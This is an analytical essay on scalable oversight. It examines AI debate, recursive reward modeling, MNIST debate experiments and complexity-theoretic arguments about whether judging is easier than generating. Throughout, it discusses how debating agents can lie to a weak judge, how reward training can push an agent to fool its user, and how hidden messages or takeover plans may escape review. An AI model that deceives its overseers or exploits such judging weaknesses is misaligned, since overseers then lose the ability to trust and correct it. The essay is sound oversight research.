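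In the post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues say the honest agent had an advantage because a picture of a 5 is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show a 5 than pixels that convincingly show something else. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because agents could reveal only non-black pixels. A black spot where an 8 has a line would have helped the honest agent show that a digit was not an 8, but the agent could not reveal it. So whether a lie is easy to refute depends partly on what evidence the honest agent may use.

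### What the experiment can and cannot show

The experiment shows that, with this judge and this kind of evidence, an honest agent can usually beat a liar that is good at choosing pixels. It does not show that training would produce honest agents, because the researchers decided in advance which agent would lie, and neither agent learned to debate. A search program with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

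Comparing debate with random pixels also makes debate look good, because in a debate someone who knows the answer picks half of the pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, adds a fairer comparison called consultancy, in which a single agent proposes an answer and chooses all the evidence for it. The judge sees 4 of the 36 square patches that make up an image.

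When the judge had learned only from random patches, debate did better than consultancy when the agents were strong. The more thoroughly the consultant searched for convincing patches, the more often it misled the judge, while accuracy under debate stayed about the same. But debate was never more than 2.9 percent better than combining the judge's guesses from many random sets of patches. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the other agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. When the judge learned from patches that the agents had chosen, consultancy did about as well as debate. In one version, where the judge saw the patches but not the agent's answer, it identified 95.8 percent of MNIST digits correctly with consultancy and 92.3 percent with the best form of debate.

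These comparisons measure how often the judge or the agent is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment, and proposes using the difference between agents' scores instead. An agent is trained on its own score, so what matters is whether it scores higher by being honest. The 2018 figures can be used for both measures, because the honest agent wins exactly when the judge accepts the correct digit.

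The biggest limitation of the MNIST experiment is that a revealed pixel cannot be false. The liar can lie only about the digit, so the honest agent never has to refute a false statement about a pixel. Debate does need at least some evidence that cannot be faked. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the coin. The MNIST agents also differ from the judge only in what they can see. Debate is meant for systems that would also be better at thinking than the judge, who might not understand their arguments even with all the evidence in view.

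Irving and colleagues also built a game in which people argue in words and can lie. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below it. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals.

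The researchers played this game and found that the honest player usually won. They limited how quickly the judge could ask for information because inventing a detailed lie takes so much effort. The game tests the central claim more directly than the MNIST experiment does, but the evidence is only a report of informal games, and the liars were people, who may find it harder than a machine to keep a long false story consistent.

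Leike and colleagues called the MNIST results promising and asked for evidence on two questions. The first is whether the central assumption holds when statements are not easy to check. Both image games end with a pixel that settles the dispute, but a debate about whether a company should change its strategy may have no such fact. The second is whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. The MNIST experiment does not test this, because its judge received only pixels and no arguments.

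## How much does complexity theory support the premise?

Both 2018 papers use complexity theory to explain how a person might supervise an agent far more capable than they are. Complexity theorists study how much time or memory a problem requires, and how quickly this grows with the problem's size. They define precisely what it means for a problem's answers to be easy to check, and a famous conjecture is that some problems of this kind are hard to solve. Leike and colleagues cite this conjecture to support Assumption 2. Irving and colleagues prove that an idealised debate can settle problems that seem harder still, but they describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only".

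### Finding a round trip and checking one

Leike and colleagues use the Hamiltonian cycle problem as their example. The problem is to decide whether a map of towns, with roads between some of them, has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. For 20 towns, there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one. When many roads are missing, perhaps only one of these works, or none. A computer that tried a billion trips per second would need almost two years to try them all. But anyone who has a working trip can check it in about 20 steps, by following the roads and ticking off the towns.

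With 40 towns, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible trips, while checking one takes about 40 steps. Better methods than trying every trip can handle 20 towns easily. But in the worst case, the time every known method needs still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

Theorists count an algorithm as quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. If the number of steps grows with the square of the size, doubling the input quadruples the work. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size *n* scales much worse, because doubling *n* from 50 to 100 multiplies the work by about 10¹⁵. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can always solve in polynomial time.

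NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, a fairly short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the question of whether the map has a round trip, a working round trip is a witness. The lecture notes *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* give another standard example, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to "true" or "false". Testing one combination of values is quick, but a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion combinations.

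Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem directly. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every other problem in NP. If the conjecture is true, the Hamiltonian cycle problem is therefore not in P.

A witness helps only when the answer is "yes". No known kind of short proof works for every map without a round trip. Some of these maps have an obvious obstacle, such as a town at the end of a single road, but for others the only evidence might be a list of all the trips that fail.

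The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable witnesses. "Is this map free of round trips?" is one such problem, because a single round trip proves that the answer is "no". Most theorists expect that NP and co-NP are different, which would mean that some correct "yes" answers to such problems have no short proof. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) recounts that the question of whether the two classes differ first motivated the study of proof systems, which are precise rules for what counts as a proof.

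### Adding an opponent

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If *H* answers a question *q* alone, the result is *H*(*q*), and the questions it can settle are those in P. They compare this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the judge's answers.

If an agent can offer the judge a witness *x*, the question becomes

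$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)$$

In words, some *x* makes the judge say "yes". This gives the class NP. Irving and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning with one agent, which may find an *x* that the judge could never have found, provided the judge can recognize it as good. Leike and colleagues use the same kind of formula for basic reward modeling, with the agent's behaviour as *x* and the user's verdict in place of *H*.

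Adding an opponent gives

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y)$$

This means there is an *x* that makes the judge say "yes" for every *y* the opponent might offer. In the vacation debate, *x* is the destination Alice names, *y* is any rival Bob might suggest, and *H* checks that *x* is at least as good as *y*. Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula.

| Statements | Formula | Complexity class | Training method |
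|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| *n*, a fixed number | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | ΣₙP | *n*-round games |
| more for larger questions | the same, with a growing number of terms | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of statements belong to the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory but not time, so it can, for example, go through an enormous collection of objects one by one while storing only a running count. Perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the game has a turn limit.

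Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which debate with optimal play gives the right answer. The number of statements in the debate grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

The proof has two parts. First, any problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula, for which Irving and colleagues cite a textbook. For example, suppose a program uses 100 bits of memory, including the record of its place in its instructions. Its memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a run that ends never repeats a state, so it takes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run she describes must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong half. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds, the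 two disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the program's instructions. Alice's midpoints are the ∃ terms of the formula, and Bob's choices are the ∀ terms.

Second, the outcome of a debate between perfect debaters reveals whether the formula is true. Alice can win whatever Bob does if it is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible debates, but the winner would have been able to win whatever the other debater did.

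Theorists have not proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even larger than P. So the theorem's claim that debate can settle more questions than plain judging can also depends on unproven conjectures, although few theorists doubt them.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. In theory, both methods can settle the questions in PSPACE, but debate can be shorter. Choosing among 500 vacation destinations takes one comparison in a debate and about nine levels of pairwise comparisons in amplification. The post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extends this comparison to other alignment proposals.

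Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification, and they also give it a formula with alternating quantifiers. One agent proposes a behaviour *x*, and a helper responds with *y* to assist the user's evaluation. But ∀*y* stands for an opponent who will find the most damaging response, and a helper that summarises the plot of a novel isn't trying to find that response. The formula fits better if the user trains the helper to find flaws.

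They also observe that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations, which suggests to them that recursive reward modeling can cover a very general space of tasks. This is weak support, because a short statement can be very hard to settle. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes fits on one line, but nobody has proved it in nearly three centuries.

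### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle a question with too many parts for the judge to examine, using the example of counting the prime numbers below some limit. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but there may be far too many numbers to check.

Six of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits it again.

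| Round | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | True count, upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7: 4 | 8–15: 3 | 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–11: 1 | 12–15: 2 | 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–13: 1 | 14–15: 1 | 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14: 0 | 15: 1 | 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have followed it there. If she had said six at the start and split every count truthfully, Bob could not have won, because every path would have ended at a number she was right about.

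Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate over the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰ of them) takes 100 rounds. The judge adds pairs of numbers and tests a single number at the end.

The agents have to do far more work. For numbers of up to *n* bits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 200 bits. Bob also needs to know which half is wrong. If Alice always puts the error in just one half and Bob has to guess, he catches her only one time in 16, and he would have almost no chance in a debate of 100 rounds.

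The example therefore gives less support to the central claim of debate than it seems to. Making up a false total takes Alice no work, while Bob must count primes to refute it reliably. The theorem guarantees that a refutation exists and that the judge can follow it, but not that finding it is easier than lying. Later theorists have tried to prove similar results for agents with limited computing power.

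### Does P ≠ NP support Assumption 2?

Leike and colleagues write that the widespread belief in P ≠ NP "supports Assumption 2". This goes further than the debate paper, which uses P and NP to illustrate different kinds of supervision and doesn't offer the conjecture as evidence about real tasks.

As of late November 2026, P ≠ NP was still unproven, though most computer scientists believed it, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). That week, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns formulas made of additions and multiplications. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both companies supplied formal proofs for a computer to check, but no mathematician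 had yet checked Anthropic's proof in full, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The same report quotes an Oxford researcher who said that P versus NP would still need new mathematical methods. Aaronson told Basu and Sabin that he feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would tell us little about Assumption 2, because P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases. It means that no quick algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem, but hard cases could still be rare. The maps a delivery company uses, for instance, might all be easy cases. *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* points out that even if P ≠ NP, one can still ask whether NP-complete problems are efficiently solvable "on average".

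A proof that P = NP would not refute Assumption 2 either. Basu and Sabin note that such a proof might not provide a method fast enough to be useful. If finding a round trip through *n* towns took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, complexity theory would class the method as quick, but 1,000 towns would require 10³⁰⁰ steps. Checking a trip would take about 1,000 steps, so evaluation would still be far easier than generation.

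"Polynomial time" can also make a judge's work sound easier than it is. A check that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion steps when *n* is 1,000. A computer can do this in seconds, but a person working at one step per second would need more than 30 years. A proof that the bank manager's task is in P therefore wouldn't show that she could finish it in her one free afternoon.

A more basic problem with the inference is that P ≠ NP can't show that the tasks people want done are in NP. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and P ≠ NP means that some of these problems are hard to solve. Leike and colleagues assume in their analogy that the user's evaluation takes polynomial time. But it is unclear whether the user can evaluate a novel, a corporate network or a company's strategy. Reward modeling is meant for tasks where nobody can write down the test that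 an answer should pass, so theorists have no formula whose complexity they could study.

The conjecture gives Assumption 2 some support. Many practical problems, including versions of scheduling and route planning, are NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, a judge with limited resources can check solutions to these problems that no fast algorithm could reliably find. A weak judge could therefore plausibly supervise a much stronger solver in some cases, though the conjecture doesn't establish how often this happens outside mathematics.

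Leike and colleagues make an exception to Assumption 2 for yes/no questions, but argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In complexity theory, this works well for a "yes" answer to a problem in NP, because the explanation can be a witness. But a "no" answer may have no short explanation, so an agent that has correctly worked out that a map has no round trip may be unable to convince the user in any reasonable time.

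### Wentworth's objection

In a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people draw too broad a lesson from P ≠ NP. He wrote that the conjecture supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy.

He gave an example in which generation is easier than verification. It is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

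One reader objected that Wentworth's example uses "generate" in a different sense from the usual discussion of NP, where the generator looks for a solution to a given problem. In his example, the generator can choose any program, while the verifier must handle whatever program it is given. Another reader noted that the trivial programs that halt are also trivial to verify, because a program without loops or recursion must halt.

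A third reader suggested a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making one is easy, since you only have to multiply two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. If you have only the product, verifying that it has this property seems to require finding the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to do that when the number is large. But the check is easy if the person who made the number also supplies the two primes. So how hard a solution is to verify can depend on what information comes with it.

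In another reply, a commenter argued that P and NP are classes of decision problems, not of proof systems, and that Wentworth had shown only that generating can be easier than verifying when the proof system is fixed. If the problem is fixed instead, and we can choose any proof system that accepts all true answers and no false ones, verifying never has to be harder than generating.

The argument takes three steps:

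1. Let *S*₁ be a proof system for the problem, and let *A* be an algorithm that finds a proof in *S*₁ whenever there is one and otherwise reports that there is none.
2. Define a new system, *S*₂, in which every proof is blank. To verify a blank proof, the checker runs *A* and accepts if *A* finds a proof in *S*₁.
3. Verifying in *S*₂ then takes no more work than generating in *S*₁.

Anyone who can answer a question can check someone else's answer by working it out again. The commenter acknowledged that this only restates that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems, and arguably many, verifying is quick in some proof system while generating is slow in all of them.

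The reply is correct about decision problems, but it doesn't help a judge who is weaker than the agent. The checker in *S*₂ has to run *A*, so it needs the same ability as the generator. The reply also shows only that verifying is no harder than generating, whereas Assumption 2 requires it to be easier.

The reply also does not cover open-ended tasks, which make up most of the tasks in the reward modeling paper. For example, a user who asks for a program that halts is asking for some *x* that passes a test, which has the same form as Leike and colleagues' formula for reward modeling. Writing another program that halts would not tell the user whether the agent's program halts. The user could use their own program instead, but then asking the agent would have been pointless.

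Wentworth's example therefore shows that generation can be easier than verification if the user has to be able to judge every possible answer, but users often don't have to. One commenter said that if somebody sent him a program and he couldn't tell whether it would halt, he would send it back and ask for another. The user could also ask for a program that halts within a million steps and run it to check. Both approaches rule out some good answers, which matters little for a task this easy but could matter a lot if the best answers are hard to understand.

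Sending unclear answers back works only if the user can recognise them. According to another reply, the real difficulty is an adversary who looks for inputs that will fool the verifier. For example, a program might seem certain to halt but contain a trick that keeps it running forever. Training an agent on the user's approval can similarly push it towards fooling the user, even if nobody intends this, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

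The difficulty remains even if every program has a time limit. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies programs that translate one problem into another. Checking that such a program correctly translates every input of a given length is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in co-NP. There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of 100 bits. A single failed input proves the program wrong, but there may be no short proof that it is right.

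Many of the things a user wants to know about an AI system's work are of this kind. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of verifying that a plan contains no hidden, dangerous message. He compared this to a problem in co-NP, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to rule out such a message. He thought checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be more like a problem in PSPACE, presumably because the answer depends on later moves and countermoves.

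This is a reason to want an opponent or critical helper who can point out flaws. If a capable opponent has searched hard and found none, the user has some evidence that the plan is sound, although this evidence is much weaker than a proof.

### What the debate theorem leaves out

Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in theory, the models and their training, rather than the judge, could limit what debate can do. They prove the theorem for agents that have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

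The complexity results also assume a judge who never makes a mistake. In a 100-round debate about prime numbers, the judge makes about 100 small checks. A judge who gets each check right 99 percent of the time will get them all right only about 37 percent of the time. The theorem also lets the designer choose a different judge for each problem, but a real debate must use human judges, who can be instructed but not redesigned.

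Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the agents' capacity limits debate in practice. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. The researchers suggest training judges, taking a majority vote among several, or identifying the questions on which people judge badly.

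A judge may also have to rule on ideas they do not understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1,729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms from an abstract branch of mathematics. A judge who has never heard of either might still see that the conclusion follows from premises both agents accept. Alice can't move on to another objection, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. But Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether an agent could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

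In theory, a debate's length need not be a problem. A judge who can follow only a few statements at a time can still settle any question in PSPACE if they can check each step separately, as a novice can when judging a game of Go. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges working this way would be weaker or make more mistakes.

The prime-counting debate also benefits from counts adding up. If the total is wrong, the error must be in one of the halves, and Bob can follow it there. But a case for changing a company's strategy may draw on sales figures, interviews and guesses about competitors, with no simple rule for combining them. Irving and colleagues say that an agent could summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation like addition, but are not sure it gives the right result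 in general.

Chance causes a further problem. Suppose the agents debate a simulation of 100 coin tosses, and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob can keep splitting the record in half, but he will always end at a single toss that came up heads, which is plausible even though the whole record has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. In this simple case Bob could point to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues do not believe that such a revealing statistic always exists. Fixing the simulation's random numbers in advance would make it predictable and satisfy the theorem, but they think real agents probably could not learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

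Finally, some questions will be too hard for any debate of practical length, so an agent must be able to justify not knowing the answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate, limited to 100 statements, about who would win a long board game. Alice says the game will take too long to settle, and they play it out, with Alice trying to prolong the game and Bob trying to win quickly. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that the outcome depends on later moves. If agents claimed ignorance too often, people would notice that debate had become useless. But if an agent gives a confident answer when it should admit ignorance, and its opponent cannot win by pointing this out, people might not notice.

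## On which tasks does the premise plausibly fail, and did the authors say so?

Complexity theory does not show which real tasks people can judge, so anyone who relies on the premise has to look at particular kinds of task. Both 2018 papers discuss many of the hard cases. Irving and colleagues devote a section to "Reasons to worry". Leike and colleagues name one exception, yes/no questions, directly after stating Assumption 2. They raise other difficulties later, mostly as practical challenges for reward modeling, so someone who read only the statement of the assumption would think yes/no questions were the main problem.

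### Answers too short to judge

Leike and colleagues say in section 1 that Assumption 2 fails for tasks with a "low-dimensional outcome space", meaning few possible outcomes, such as yes/no questions. Irving and colleagues mention one such question, "Should we interview Eve?", which an agent answers after reading Eve's résumé and past work. A recruiter who receives only the word "no" can't tell whether the agent was careful or tossed a coin. She can check the answer only by reading the material herself, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

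The paper's remedy is to ask for an explanation as well, but some correct answers have no known short explanation, such as "no" when asked whether a map has a round trip. The remedy can also fail when an expert cannot put a judgment into words. An experienced recruiter may sense from many small details that Eve would be unhappy in the job. Even if the recruiter listed those details accurately, another person might be unable to check the conclusion.

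An explanation can also be easy to check and have little to do with the answer. Suppose the recruiter's approval is the agent's reward. The agent may learn which reasons recruiters like, such as "Eve changed jobs twice in three years". That reason may be true but weak evidence of how well Eve would work. Leike and colleagues mention a similar risk in section 5.5, where they discuss using natural language to make a reward model easier to understand. They say that researchers would probably have to train the model specifically for this, "without producing rationalizations". They do not repeat the warning for yes/no answers.

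Debate handles the recruiter's case better, since an opponent could point out that both of Eve's former employers went bankrupt. Irving and colleagues suggest in section 5.4 that we may not want an answer if it has no explanation that a person could follow. An agent that gives such answers might be stronger but less trustworthy, and they think people could still get most of the benefits by waiting for agents that can explain themselves, if the delay is acceptable. This policy is sensible for many questions, but it means going without answers that people cannot check.

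Leike added further exceptions in a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written when he worked at OpenAI. He defends "evaluation is easier than generation" as a very general principle, but says that writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is also easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, or to hash it (turn it into a short code that nobody can turn back into the picture), but very difficult to tell from the resulting data alone whether it came from a picture of a dog. Leike notes that this is what makes cryptography possible.

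Asking for an explanation works well for the hashed picture, because the person who made the code can hand over the photograph and anyone can hash it and compare the results. A signer has no such evidence to hand over, although someone who watched the signing could vouch for the signature. In both examples, the maker has information that the judge lacks. Few people will ask an AI system for signatures, but a system that has read far more than its user may have the same kind of advantage on ordinary tasks.

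### Outcomes the user cannot assess

In section 3.2, Leike and colleagues list outcomes that are hard for people to evaluate because they are technical, complex, slow to appear or very high-dimensional. Their example of a very high-dimensional outcome is a neural network's internal activations, the many numbers it computes while processing an input. They propose recursive reward modeling for all of these, but it seems to suit some much better than others.

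Helpers can do a lot when the user lacks expertise or equipment. Leike's 2022 essay gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often do not contain the claimed amount of active ingredients and are sometimes contaminated. Without expensive laboratory equipment, buyers can only take the supplements and see how they feel. A helper that tests the pills could reliably tell them what the pills contain.

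Helpers cannot make slow effects appear sooner. If an agent proposes to introduce a new gene into an ecosystem, a helper can predict the effects, but the user still has to judge the prediction. The helper may have learned from earlier introductions with known results, which is useful if the new gene resembles the earlier ones. Leike and colleagues suggest using feedback from real-world results to judge breakdowns, but that feedback would come too late for the first ecosystem that receives the gene.

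The remedy is hardest to apply to a neural network's activations. The paper suggests using helpers to interpret what happens inside the new agent, but it also lists activations among the things that people have trouble judging, so the user would need further helpers to judge the interpretation. This chain of helpers must end in a claim that a person can check, such as a prediction that the agent will stop recognising faces if researchers switch off a certain part of the network. The paper does not say what these claims would be.

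Section 3.2 also contains the warning that an evaluation must not omit anything the user cares about, and the proposal to have an agent look for omissions. Elsewhere the paper is more ambitious. Section 2.1 lists incentives that a badly chosen reward function can create. For example, an agent may have no reason to avoid irreversible side effects, or may have a reason to cheat when its supervisor is absent. Section 3.1 says that reward modeling aims to solve all of these problems, and supports this aim with a short proof:

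1. Call the record of everything an agent has observed and done its history, and let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent avoids all the listed problems.
2. If *H* is not empty, there is a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in *H*.
3. An agent that behaves optimally under this reward function will therefore avoid the problems.

The proof shows that a correct reward function exists, but not that a user could teach it. To teach it, the user would have to recognise which histories belong in *H*, and a history with a well-hidden side effect may look just like one without it. Leike and colleagues warn that the reward model may lack the capacity to represent the function, may need too much data to learn it, or may generalise badly. They do not list the user's mistakes among these obstacles.

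### Judges who get debates wrong

Irving and colleagues are more direct about human error. In Section 5.1 they discuss belief bias and cite psychological research for some of their remedies. For example, Stanovich and West found in 1997 that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how biased people would be, so developers might give more weight to better judges. People also scored higher on science tests in a 2014 study when the instructions directed them to what is known rather than to what they believe. The evidence on time pressure was mixed.

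Another suggestion, a majority vote among several judges, helps only if most judges are more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 judges has a 60 percent chance of being right and they err independently, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each judge's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 25 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes a wrong verdict more likely on the questions where belief bias is most serious.

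The debaters will also learn to adapt to the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues think this would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. They acknowledge that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, where the judge may have to give up a firmly held view. They suggest testing debate on questions that people tend to get wrong on their own, to see whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. Developers can also ask the judge for an opinion after each statement, and if the judge is still changing sides with every statement at the end, the debate has not worked.

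For judges who do not know the concepts under discussion, section 5.2 relies on reducing the dispute to a step they can check mechanically, as in the debate about free functors. Section 5.3 explains that there may be no such step, because people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise. For example, whether a business partner acted "in good faith" depends on a sense of what decent partners do, and a judge who lacks that sense cannot get it from a definition.

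A sound argument may also use a method of reasoning that the judge does not know. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives the right result 99 percent of the time. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick. A judge who knows no probability theory may side with the debater who says 99 percent. The other debater must first convince the judge that the calculation is valid. Irving and colleagues think that more complex arguments might depend on methods that no person knows yet, and that it might be impossible to convince a judge that those methods are sound.

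The same section covers evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose 12 people have left a department within a year, each for an ordinary reason. A debate that examines only one departure will find nothing wrong, although the total may be alarming. Letting one debater challenge the other's summary of the evidence works well if the debaters only need to count departures. But if several people left because a popular colleague had gone, their departures are not separate pieces of evidence, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give them together.

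Irving and colleagues want to study these problems through debates between people, where the debaters are experts with more time or information than the judge. They think it matters how debate fails on questions that people cannot judge, because honest ignorance is fine but "successful lies could be disastrous."

In section 5.9, Irving and colleagues suggest another way to challenge a misleading sample from a random process like the 100 coin tosses. Suppose a city asks whether to evacuate before a storm, and Alice presents a simulation in which the storm turns away from the coast. Bob may be unable to find a wrong step, but he can present an equally plausible simulation in which the storm hits the city. That would show the judge that one simulation cannot settle the question. Irving and colleagues point out that Bob could also use this tactic dishonestly, by answering a reasonable simulation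 with a very unlikely one.

They also note that even simple statistics make debates longer. If two agents dispute the average of a million numbers and halve the data in each round, they need about 20 rounds to reach a single number. The agents must also compute the average of each part they discuss and describe it in a way the judge can understand.

### Claims that nothing is wrong

The premise might fail when the claim to be evaluated is that something has no flaws, but neither paper names this as a possible exception. Debate relies on an opponent to find flaws the judge would miss. If the opponent doesn't point any out, the judge has to decide whether there are no flaws or the opponent missed one.

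In a long argument in the comments under Wentworth's post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one commenter who was optimistic about delegating work to AI said that most people's intuitions about verification come from everyday experience, not complexity theory. The commenter argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them more easily than they can write it. The commenter thought these cases were relevant because they are common in the situations where people want to delegate.

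A sceptic replied that people choose such examples because the work in them is easy to check. Such work is also the easiest to outsource, so it will be common wherever people delegate. The objection applies to some of Leike's evidence too. In his 2022 essay, he argues that any sport worth watching is easier to judge than to play well, since otherwise the audience could not follow it. But a game that nobody could judge would not become a spectator sport, so spectator sports are weak evidence about tasks in general.

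The sceptic then reconsidered the optimist's examples:

- Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.
- Catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators are not expected to catch all or even most of it.
- Writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure.

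The optimist answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if an error in one meant a death sentence, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud. The optimist granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but said this was almost entirely because an attacker can hide one flaw in one place and the defender has to search everywhere for it.

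The optimist's main reply was that verification becomes easy again once somebody points out the flaw. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it does. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same point about bugs. If AI systems can find the flaws, people only have to confirm them.

Another participant objected that this does not rule out remaining flaws. A person could keep asking an AI system to point out problems, and keep fixing them, without gaining any reason to trust the system when it reports that everything is fine. The problems might also be easy to fix individually but hard to fix together. For example, a medical test can avoid every false alarm by always coming back negative, or avoid missing any patient by always coming back positive, but avoiding both errors is hard. The optimist had already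 left the discussion and did not reply.

The objection matters more when a missed flaw would do more harm. If a program has ten vulnerabilities and a helper has a 90 percent chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Finding nine out of ten flaws may be enough for someone reviewing a paper, but an attacker who wants to rob a bank needs only the one that was missed. A second helper would raise the chance of finding all ten to about 90 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but it would add nothing if both missed the same kind of flaw.

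The optimist's reply also applies only to correct claims. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, independent researchers found that AI models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible-sounding vulnerabilities in code that developers have already fixed. Security contractors had largely agreed with the severity ratings that Anthropic's model Mythos gave to vulnerabilities, but nobody outside the company could tell how many false alarms its unfiltered output contained. Separating false alarms from real vulnerabilities takes skilled people. A working attack can prove that a vulnerability is real, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a report is false.

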